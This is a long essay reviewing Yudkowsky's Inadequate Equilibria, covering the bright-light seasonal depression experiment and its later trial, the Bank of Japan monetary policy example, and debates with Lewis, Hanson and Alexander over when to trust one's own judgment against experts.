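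Yudkowsky was right not to treat silence in the literature as a refutation, partly because a search can miss relevant work. He missed the success of light rooms, which would have encouraged him, perhaps because the literature on them uses different words from the literature on light boxes.

Yudkowsky made his cheapest check only after hanging the first hundred or so bulbs. He paid $6 for a used collection of papers on SAD, in case the best research wasn't online. It contained nothing on all-day light as bright as the light in his apartment. He called this a weak test and said he would hesitate to bet at odds far from even on whether some researcher had already tried the idea. He should have bought the book first, since it cost less than 1% of his estimate for the lights.

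He handled the bulbs themselves more cautiously. He wasn't sure that higher American prices reflected higher quality, so he ordered the cheapest bulbs he could find from Hong Kong. They were dim and had poor color, so he switched to the expensive ones. Plenty of people buy and sell light bulbs, and after one failed attempt to beat the market, he accepted that the higher prices reflected quality.

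### The trial that the book inspired

Sandkühler, Brochhagen and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in a randomized trial, reported in *100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*. For four weeks, some patients spent at least six hours a day in a very brightly lit room at home, while the others used a standard 10,000-lux light box for 30 minutes a day. All 62 who started were still available at the end, and none reported significant adverse effects. Symptoms improved considerably and by similar amounts in both groups.

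This is good news for people who dislike sitting in front of a light box, but it doesn't confirm Yudkowsky's claim, which was about patients who hadn't improved with one. Since the light-box group improved considerably, most people in the trial were probably not such patients. A direct test would recruit only people who had used a light box properly without improving, and give half of them brighter rooms.

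A similar average improvement also doesn't show that the treatments are equally good. If each group had 31 patients, the margin of error on the difference between them would be roughly plus or minus half a standard deviation. For comparison, *BioClock*, the protocol for another light-therapy trial, cites meta-analyses in which light therapy for SAD has an effect of 0.60 to 1.08 standard deviations. Bright rooms could therefore be noticeably better or worse than light boxes and still produce the result Sandkühler and colleagues obtained.

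The trial had no placebo group, and SAD patients often recover on a placebo. In an earlier trial that *BioClock* describes, 61% of patients recovered after three weeks of bright light, but so did 32% of those who got dim light. The same caution applies to Yudkowsky's report about his wife, because she knew what he was trying and how much trouble he had gone to.

Within the bright-room group, patients who got more lux did tend to improve more, which gives his view some support. But Sandkühler and colleagues call this analysis exploratory, and they randomized patients between rooms and boxes, not between brighter and dimmer rooms. A small Dutch trial suggests brightness matters less than one might think. In *Low-intensity blue-enriched white light (750 lux) and standard bright light*, Meesters, Dekker and colleagues (2011) gave each treatment to 11 patients. Depression scores fell by 76% with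 the dimmer, bluer light and by 65% with the standard 10,000 lux, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the two lights also differed in color, and Meesters and colleagues note that other studies found stronger light more effective.

A later trial may not settle the matter either. Giordano, Longo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficacy of Collimated Light Therapy for Seasonal Affective Disorder*, plan to compare a light box with six hours a day of parallel beams that imitate sunlight. If the beams do better, it will be hard to tell whether their direction, brightness or longer exposure made the difference. The trial also excludes anyone who has had light therapy in the previous four months, so a patient whose light box has just failed could not take part.

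For someone in Brienne Yudkowsky's position, trying more light still looks reasonable. In a discussion of *Preprint is out! 100,000 lumens to treat seasonal affective disorder*, one of the researchers estimated the cost of electricity at about €2 a day, or about €240 for a four-month winter. There is still little evidence that more light will work where a light box has failed, beyond Yudkowsky's and Chapman's own experience.

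### Five questions

The questions below are reconstructed from Yudkowsky's reasoning about the lights, since he gives no checklist for finding opportunities. The answers show why the same idea could be a good experiment but a poor business.

| Question | Treating one person at home | Getting rich from the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Which resource do you want? | Relief for her | Money |
| Who competes for it, and how hard? | Almost nobody | Investors and lighting companies, constantly |
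| What must the system give you? | Bulbs, which anyone can buy | Capital, customers and probably a clinical trial |
| How many parts are broken? | It hardly matters, because you can go around them | At least two: researchers gain little from a trial, and manufacturers gain little from paying for it |
| What cheap check comes first? | A search and a $6 book | Taking advance orders |

The question about competitors is the easiest to answer badly. Yudkowsky warns that anyone who relaxes their self-skepticism "even slightly" can invent an argument that almost any system is inadequate. One can reason in a circle that because nobody has taken an opportunity, nobody must be looking for such opportunities, and so the opportunity must be real. Yudkowsky describes Hanson as arguing backward in a similar way, for example that an organization that doesn't use prediction markets must not care much about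 accurate estimates. The argument is convincing only with separate evidence of what people want, such as what their employers reward or how they spend their working hours.

Competition also changes over time. Yudkowsky says that for a short period after the Second World War, American research funding grew faster than universities could train graduate students, and scientists could pursue ideas they liked. A researcher seeking a grant for an unfashionable project had a better chance then than now.

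When a project needs resources from the system, people often confuse the wealth that exists with the wealth that is available. Yudkowsky's example is a plan to fund a project by appealing to Bill Gates. Gates has billions of dollars, but so many people compete for every dollar and minute he sets aside for philanthropy that a stranger won't even get to speak to him.

### When you need other people's cooperation

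Doing good is often a mixed case, because the good you want to do is neglected but many others compete for the money you need to do it. Suppose a new charity does ten times as much good per dollar as a typical one. Donors give little weight to this, so it raises only a fifth as much, say $200,000 instead of $1 million. It still does twice as much good (10 × 1/5 = 2), so it is worth starting even though it will stay small.

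The charity also faces Hanson's objection, in *Why Be Contrarian?*, that outsiders lose much of their advantage when they must work through institutions. In one of his examples of acting directly, a driver with a GPS can find a better route than the official road signs give, because sign officials often send traffic the long way round to please local residents. Unlike the driver, the charity needs other people's cooperation, because it depends on donors. If competing for them takes up half its budget, it does only five times as much good per dollar as a typical charity, so with a fifth of the money it does the same amount of good.

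Hanson finds it telling that Yudkowsky makes exceptions for two organizations he helped to found: the donor-funded Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky says can do better than academia, and the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning techniques. Yudkowsky finds it "conceivable" that the world's rate of innovation would rise noticeably if the center had twenty times its budget, spent four years improving its methods and then trained a group of promising biotechnology students for a year. The plan would depend heavily on donors, and then on the universities, companies and regulators the students would have to deal with.

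The objection is weaker for projects that need only a few willing people, such as the light trial. Yudkowsky had decided not to try to interest SAD researchers in his results, because when nobody does something there is "usually a deeper reason" than that nobody thought of it. Yet within five years researchers had run a trial and published it in a psychiatric journal. They credit his book and Chapman's posts with inspiring them, and say they found their funding through online communities interested in effective altruism, the attempt to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Yudkowsky helped them find it. In terms of his model of academia, unusual researchers had met unusual funders. Changing what doctors prescribe would require many more people to agree, so Hanson's doubts would carry more weight there.

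### Neglected problems

*Why Be Contrarian?* quotes the book's advice to people who want to do something unusually well, which is often to "seek out the most neglected problems". Effective altruists commonly judge problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. One version of the framework multiplies three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

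The first ratio measures importance, the second tractability and the third neglectedness. When you multiply them, the intermediate units cancel. If one problem receives $10 million a year and another $1 billion, an extra $1 million increases the resources for the first by 10% and for the second by 0.1%. If the two problems are equally important and tractable, the money does a hundred times as much good on the first.

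Critics of this reasoning point out that people may neglect a problem for good reason. If experienced funders have looked at it and given up, it may well be a hundred times harder to make progress on, which would cancel the advantage of working on something neglected. Yudkowsky's approach, which is to ask what the people who passed up an opportunity would have gained by taking it, helps to tell whether they had good reason. A simple strategy for beating the stock market that nobody uses almost certainly doesn't work, since thousands of professionals would have profited from it. Few people had much to gain from testing bright rooms, so the lack of research was little evidence of whether they worked.

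How neglected a problem is also depends on how narrowly you define it. When Yudkowsky tried all-day bright light at home, there was almost no research on it. Light therapy for SAD in general had not been neglected, since the meta-analyses that *BioClock* cites cover about 20 trials and 1,200 patients. Those trials alone might lead you to conclude that nothing simple was left to test, but if you ignored them, you would underestimate how much was known.

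People who use the framework often assume that the first dollars spent on a problem achieve the most. That can be wrong when a project has a minimum useful size. For example, researchers would need about 350 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.3 standard deviations for bright rooms over light boxes. Another trial with 62 patients would probably leave the question open, unless someone later combined its results with those of other trials.

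## When to trust your own judgment against the experts

Someone who finds a neglected opportunity has usually also concluded that the experts missed it. Yudkowsky thinks this conclusion is sometimes reasonable. He never sets out his argument as a list, but it runs roughly like this:

1. Experts are reliable where being right pays, and where anyone who spots an error can profit by correcting it.
2. Some institutions don't reward being right.
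3. An outsider can often tell which institutions these are by looking at incentives.
4. On questions that such an institution decides, an outsider who can follow the arguments may therefore trust their own reading of them.

Bad incentives make an institution's mistakes less surprising, so an outsider's own reading can count for more, but they don't prove that the institution is wrong. Suppose you detect a serious mistake 80% of the time when there is one, and wrongly think you see one 20% of the time when there isn't. If only one heavily traded share price in a thousand contains such a mistake, a price that looks wrong to you has about a 0.4% chance of being wrong. If one central bank policy in five contains one, a policy that looks wrong to you has a 50% chance of being wrong. In this invented example, you could reasonably defer to the market on the share price and still take your own view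 of the bank's policy seriously.

Later in the book, Yudkowsky estimates how often readers can expect to succeed. As quoted in *Why Be Contrarian?*, he says they may get between zero and two chances in a lifetime to improve substantially on civilization's knowledge, each after years of work. About once a year, they may combine existing unorthodox ideas into something that beats the standard advice, though only for themselves. They will have many more chances to pick the right side in a dispute between experts. He compares this to guessing which of four runners will win a 50-kilometer race, which is much easier than winning it.

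His warning that people can invent an argument for almost any system's inadequacy applies to all of these. In a later chapter he gives the example of someone who dismisses physicists' views on the Higgs boson on the grounds that academia is broken. He also describes a time when his girlfriend had a headache and saw lopsided blobs of color. He feared a stroke and wondered why the emergency room staff were so calm, but she was having a migraine.

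### The Bank of Japan

Yudkowsky's opening example is a dispute between experts. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he says that before 2013 Japan's central bank created too little money, which cost the country trillions of dollars in real economic growth. He got this view from economists' blogs, especially Scott Sumner's. A friend objected that the slump could have other causes, such as an aging population and heavy regulation, and asked how he could claim to know.

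Yudkowsky answered that investors also knew the Bank of Japan's policy was harmful. Share prices already reflected the expected damage, so selling Japanese shares short would not have paid. Only the Bank's committee could change the policy, and its members earned no bonus if the economy did better.

If investors thought the old policy was harmful, shares should have risen when it changed. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, set out to double the money supply under pressure from Prime Minister Shinzo Abe. Shioji (2026) says in *Reflecting on Japan's "Transcendental" Monetary Policy* that many researchers accept that the change raised share prices and weakened the yen. That fits Yudkowsky's account, though shares may also have risen because a weaker yen makes exporters' foreign earnings worth more in yen, whatever happens to the rest of the economy.

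Yudkowsky also wrote that real GDP, the country's output adjusted for inflation, had been falling before the change and grew by 2.3% immediately after it. In a 2023 LessWrong post, Matthew Barnett compared this with official data and found that real GDP had fallen only during the Great Recession. It grew by about 2.0% in 2013, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend afterwards. Inflation stayed below the Bank's 2% target until 2022, apart from a jump in April 2014 that Barnett attributed to a sales tax increase. Himino (2025), the Bank's deputy governor, likewise writes in *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy* that real GDP had grown steadily since 2004 except during the financial crisis and the pandemic.

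Sumner replied that the new policy did raise real GDP, but that "trillions" seemed excessive. He pointed out that unemployment fell well below its level in the small boom of 2006. Japan's working-age population was also growing more slowly, which should have worsened the trend in output. He thought Barnett had shown that Yudkowsky might be wrong, but not that he was. Barnett agreed that a modest benefit was plausible.

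A flat trend can hide a benefit if growth would otherwise have slowed. In *Measuring Policy Effects since the Introduction of Quantitative and Qualitative Monetary Easing*, Haba, Izawa and colleagues (2025) estimated how interest rates and expected inflation might have moved without the new policy. They fed these paths into the Bank's model of the economy and compared the results with what happened. They found that from 2013 to mid-2023 the policy raised real GDP by an average of 1.3% to 1.8% and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. A chart in the study, as described in BNN Bloomberg's *Japan Stimulus Staved Off Years of Deflation, BOJ Study Says* (2024), shows prices falling until around 2022 without the stimulus. All five authors work for the Bank, and their estimates depend on the paths they assumed.

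Japan's economy produced about $5 trillion a year in 2013, so Haba and colleagues' estimate comes to between $65 billion and $90 billion a year, or less than $1 trillion over the decade. For the old policy to have cost $2 trillion between 1999, when the Bank first cut interest rates to zero, and 2013, output would have had to be nearly 3% too low on average, which is 1.6 to 2.2 times the effect they found. That is possible, since the new policy fell short of its own target and a more forceful one might have achieved more, but nobody has shown that the loss was that large.

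Some economists were disappointed by how little the new policy did. In *Rethinking the Power of Forward Guidance*, Gertler (2017) wrote that it had "only very limited success" in raising inflation, and that one could no longer blame Japan's stagnation on monetary mismanagement. He disclosed that he was an outside adviser to the Bank. In the standard models he examined, if a central bank credibly raises its inflation target by one percentage point, inflation rises by the same amount almost at once. In Japan, long-term inflation expectations were about 1% in early 2013, rose slowly and then fell back. Gertler argues that people had never seen the Bank hit a target, and had to see it do so before they would believe it.

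If Gertler is right, the old policy may have done lasting harm by letting people get used to stable or falling prices. The Tokyo Foundation, a Japanese research institute, also argues that the Bank of Japan's long reluctance to use unconventional measures hindered the fight against deflation. But Gertler's explanation also means that reversing the policy could not have repaired the damage as quickly as Yudkowsky thought it had.

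The Bank published its own review in December 2024, by which time it owned more than half of all outstanding Japanese government bonds. Kihara and Yamazaki (2024), in *BOJ says unconventional policies cannot replace traditional rate policy*, report its conclusion that the easing had affected expectations to some degree but not enough to anchor inflation at 2%. Kazuo Ueda, Kuroda's successor as governor, summarized the findings a week later in *Achievement of the 2 Percent Price Stability Target and Japan's Economy* (2024). He said the easing had helped end deflation in the mid-2010s and that its overall effect so far appeared positive, though harmful side effects might still emerge. Arab News' *Economists see BOJ's policy review as insufficient* (2024) reports the criticism that the Bank had not analyzed these side effects adequately.

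Shioji, one of eight scholars who wrote commentaries for the review, thinks the policy had its greatest effect in the 2020s, years after Yudkowsky's book came out. Prices were rising around the world then, and the Bank of Japan kept its policy loose instead of raising interest rates.

So the critics of the old policy were probably right that Japan needed easier money. But Yudkowsky was wrong about what happened next, and he greatly overstated how clearly events had settled the argument.

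### Two successes and no failure rate

LessWrong readers disagreed about how much this error matters. One argued that the Bank only illustrated how to think about incentives, so the reasoning holds even if the example is wrong. Barnett replied that it was one of the book's two main anecdotes about knowing better than the experts. If Yudkowsky was mistaken about the case that came most readily to mind, he probably knows better than the experts less often than he thinks.

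Another reader thought the theory had not been tested, because the Bank never created the inflation that Sumner and Yudkowsky wanted. Barnett answered that if the old policy had been costing trillions, even a partial change should have had a large and visible effect.

Yudkowsky's own wording supports Barnett. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, he presents the episode as a rare case in which a government tried the advice and everyone could see the result, so he was using it as evidence. He relies on it much less in the second chapter, where he says only that a central bank can persist in a mistake because nobody else is allowed to overrule it, which is true however much Japan's mistake cost.

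The episode also shows that someone can follow the right expert and still misunderstand him. As another commenter noted, Sumner wanted the Bank to raise growth in nominal GDP, which is total output not adjusted for price changes. Yudkowsky judged the policy by real GDP instead, and got those figures wrong.

Even two good examples would prove little without a count of the failures. Suppose someone disagrees with experts on 20 independent questions and has only a 10% chance of being right on each. The probability of being right at least twice is 1 − 0.9^20 − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9^19, or about 61%, so most people with this low accuracy would have two successes to cite.

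Yudkowsky describes the Bank and light bulb examples as cherry-picked, and admits that he was badly wrong to endorse Gary Taubes's theories about obesity. He also lost money to the same skeptical friend by betting that AI would improve more slowly than it did. These admissions are to his credit, but readers still can't tell how often he is right.

He also argues that the Bank is a flawed test because governments adopt only a critic's most respectable proposals, which are the most likely to have expert support already. One commenter imagines someone with 50 proposals. Governments adopt ten of them, and eight work. The record looks excellent, but 30 of the others may have been obviously foolish to any expert. A second commenter replies that this person could show experts the whole list and drop whatever they call foolish. That is sensible, but it means relying on the experts' judgment for most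 of the list.

### The case for deferring

Some people do hold the view Yudkowsky attacks, though some readers doubted it. *Inadequacy and Modesty* quotes the software developer Hal Finney, who chose to follow majority opinion by default on most issues. The essay *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* calls Yudkowsky's main point correct but fairly obvious, and its author had never come across the extreme modesty he describes.

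A more careful defense of modesty appeared two days before Yudkowsky posted his second chapter. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Lewis, 2017) argues that on almost any question, you should give your own conviction no more weight than that of one other equally competent person. In Lewis's example, two equally good judges, Adam and Beatrice, look at a tree and share all their reasons. Adam still thinks there is an 80% chance that it is an oak, and Beatrice thinks 40%. An outsider who knows only their estimates and that they are equally good judges should say 60%. Over thousands of trees, averaging their estimates would produce smaller errors than always siding with Adam. Adam knows everything the outsider knows, so he should say 60% too. If he then moves back toward 80% because the leaves look right to him, he counts the leaves twice, since they already shaped his first estimate.

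If people's errors are independent and similar in size, averaging *n* opinions reduces the typical error to 1/√*n* of a single opinion's, or about a third for ten people. When the others know more than you do, you should move further toward their opinions. Lewis compares an amateur who disagrees with experts to a sundial that disagrees with an atomic clock.

Yudkowsky asks people who think they have found a broken institution, "How are you better?" Bad incentives can make experts less reliable but still leave them at least as reliable as their critics. Economists may have political biases, but so do amateurs, who also know less economics. Drug companies want favorable results whether or not a drug works, but such results are easier to get when it does.

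This is the strongest objection to the last step of Yudkowsky's argument. In the invented central bank example, the answer depends on how often you see mistakes that aren't there. If that happens 50% of the time instead of 20%, a policy that looks wrong to you has only a 29% chance of being wrong. Lewis thinks even the best contrarians are like venture capitalists, who are right more often than chance but still wrong more often than not.

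He disagrees less with the second chapter. He accepts that expertise has gaps. For example, he says public health experts know a lot about smoking but usually much less about nicotine itself. He also accepts that people may know best what works for them, which is most of what Yudkowsky claimed about his wife's lights. Yudkowsky's account of incentives helps explain why gaps in expertise exist.

Lewis's rule is harder to apply to the Bank of Japan, because you must first decide who counts as an expert. The Bank's board consisted of professionals, but its critics included Ben Bernanke and several Nobel laureates. Lewis acknowledges this difficulty with an example from the early 1940s. Most explosives experts would have said that no one would soon build a vastly more powerful explosive, but the physicists working on the atomic bomb would have disagreed. You need to know something about the subject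 yourself to choose between the two groups.

He also quotes Sumner, the economist whose judgment Yudkowsky preferred to the Bank's. Sumner says he should argue for his own view, but if he became dictator, "we should implement the consensus view of optimal policy, not our own." Sumner may have believed that the consensus was already against the Bank. Still, he had less confidence in his own judgment as a guide to policy than Yudkowsky had in it.

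The same distinction helps with another problem, which is that deferring to others can slow a group's progress toward the truth. A reader of Lewis's essay simulated a crowd whose members guess a cow's weight in turn, each mixing their own estimate with the average so far. The more they deferred, the more slowly the crowd approached the truth. If the second person gives 90% of the weight to the first person's guess, the first person's opinion makes up 95% of the average of their two guesses. Lewis recommends telling others what you think on the evidence alone, but basing your own decisions on a view that also takes their opinions into account.

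Lewis has a weaker answer to the charge that strong modesty undermines itself. Few philosophers who study disagreement accept strong modesty, so a modest person should apparently defer to them and give it up. Lewis exempts modesty from its own rule and admits that this is inelegant. A commenter on the LessWrong version, which Lewis posted as Thrasymachus, said that Yudkowsky's "modest epistemology" covers more than this strong form. Refuting Lewis would therefore not refute milder versions, on which expert disagreement should only make you less confident.

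### Choosing between experts

Hanson mainly criticizes the claim that readers can often pick the right side in an expert dispute. In *Why Be Contrarian?*, he calls *Inadequate Equilibria* "really two separate books" and recommends the larger one, on how people acting for themselves can beat official advice. But reasonable people could all agree about that, and it doesn't show that a reader can tell which of two disagreeing economists is right. To do that reliably, Hanson says, the reader must be better than the economists themselves, not just the general public, at judging who is trustworthy.

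Yudkowsky replies that some people are better at this and can know it, just as someone awake can know that she is awake even though a dreamer may not realize that he is dreaming. He cites his own efforts to reason with probabilities and to abandon beliefs he has already invested in. He also says that around 10% of undergraduates escape any given bias in laboratory tests, so joining them should be possible with practice. But different students may escape different biases. If each student had an independent 10% chance of escaping each bias, only one in a thousand would escape a given set of three.

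Yudkowsky accepts that two people who fully trust each other's reasoning should not keep disagreeing. He applies this to two associates, and thinks the world would look very different if most people reasoned as well as they do. Hanson finds no evidence in the book that the signs Yudkowsky relies on identify better judges, or that their advantage is large enough to justify so much disagreement. Yudkowsky concedes that many people who look for contrarian experts end up trusting faith healers.

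Hanson suggests one way to connect the two books. If prestigious experts deny that their institutions are broken, and others are reluctant to contradict them, people willing to be cynical will be right more often. That would justify some trust in obscure critics of prestigious institutions. This argument applies less to the Bank of Japan, whose critics were at least as prestigious as its board.

### What modesty is for

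Yudkowsky also argues from results, saying he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates "accomplishing great deeds through the strength of their diffidence." In *Book Review*, Alexander objects that modesty exists to prevent serious mistakes. His father used to attend sales presentations for time-shares, which give buyers the use of a holiday home for part of each year, and came away convinced every time. The family reminded him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he didn't buy.

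People who avoid a mistake have no success story to tell about it. Suppose ten unconventional ideas all look promising, but nine would lose $1,000 each and one would gain $5,000. Someone who tries all ten loses $4,000 overall but has one impressive success to describe. Yudkowsky's test would favor this person over someone who tries none of the ideas and ends up $4,000 better off.

Alexander agrees that people can take modesty too far. For example, they shouldn't give evolution a 50% chance of being true just because half of Americans reject it. But he complains that Yudkowsky gives only vague guidance on when to distrust a convincing argument. Yudkowsky advises thinking mostly about the subject itself, less often about who is reliable, and even less often about whether someone else is a better judge of reliability. He adds that his readers are probably more rational than average. Alexander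 compares this to an investment guide that tells its reader to buy lots of stocks because he is a great investor, and is addressed only to Warren Buffett.

This criticism, too, applies mainly to the later chapters. In the second chapter, Yudkowsky recommends asking who gains from a situation. Asking that would have protected Alexander's father, since salespeople earn money by making time-shares sound attractive. But the father had already heard the salespeople explain why their offer was different, and he believed them. A flat rule against buying at such presentations would have protected him even when he couldn't find the flaw in the pitch.
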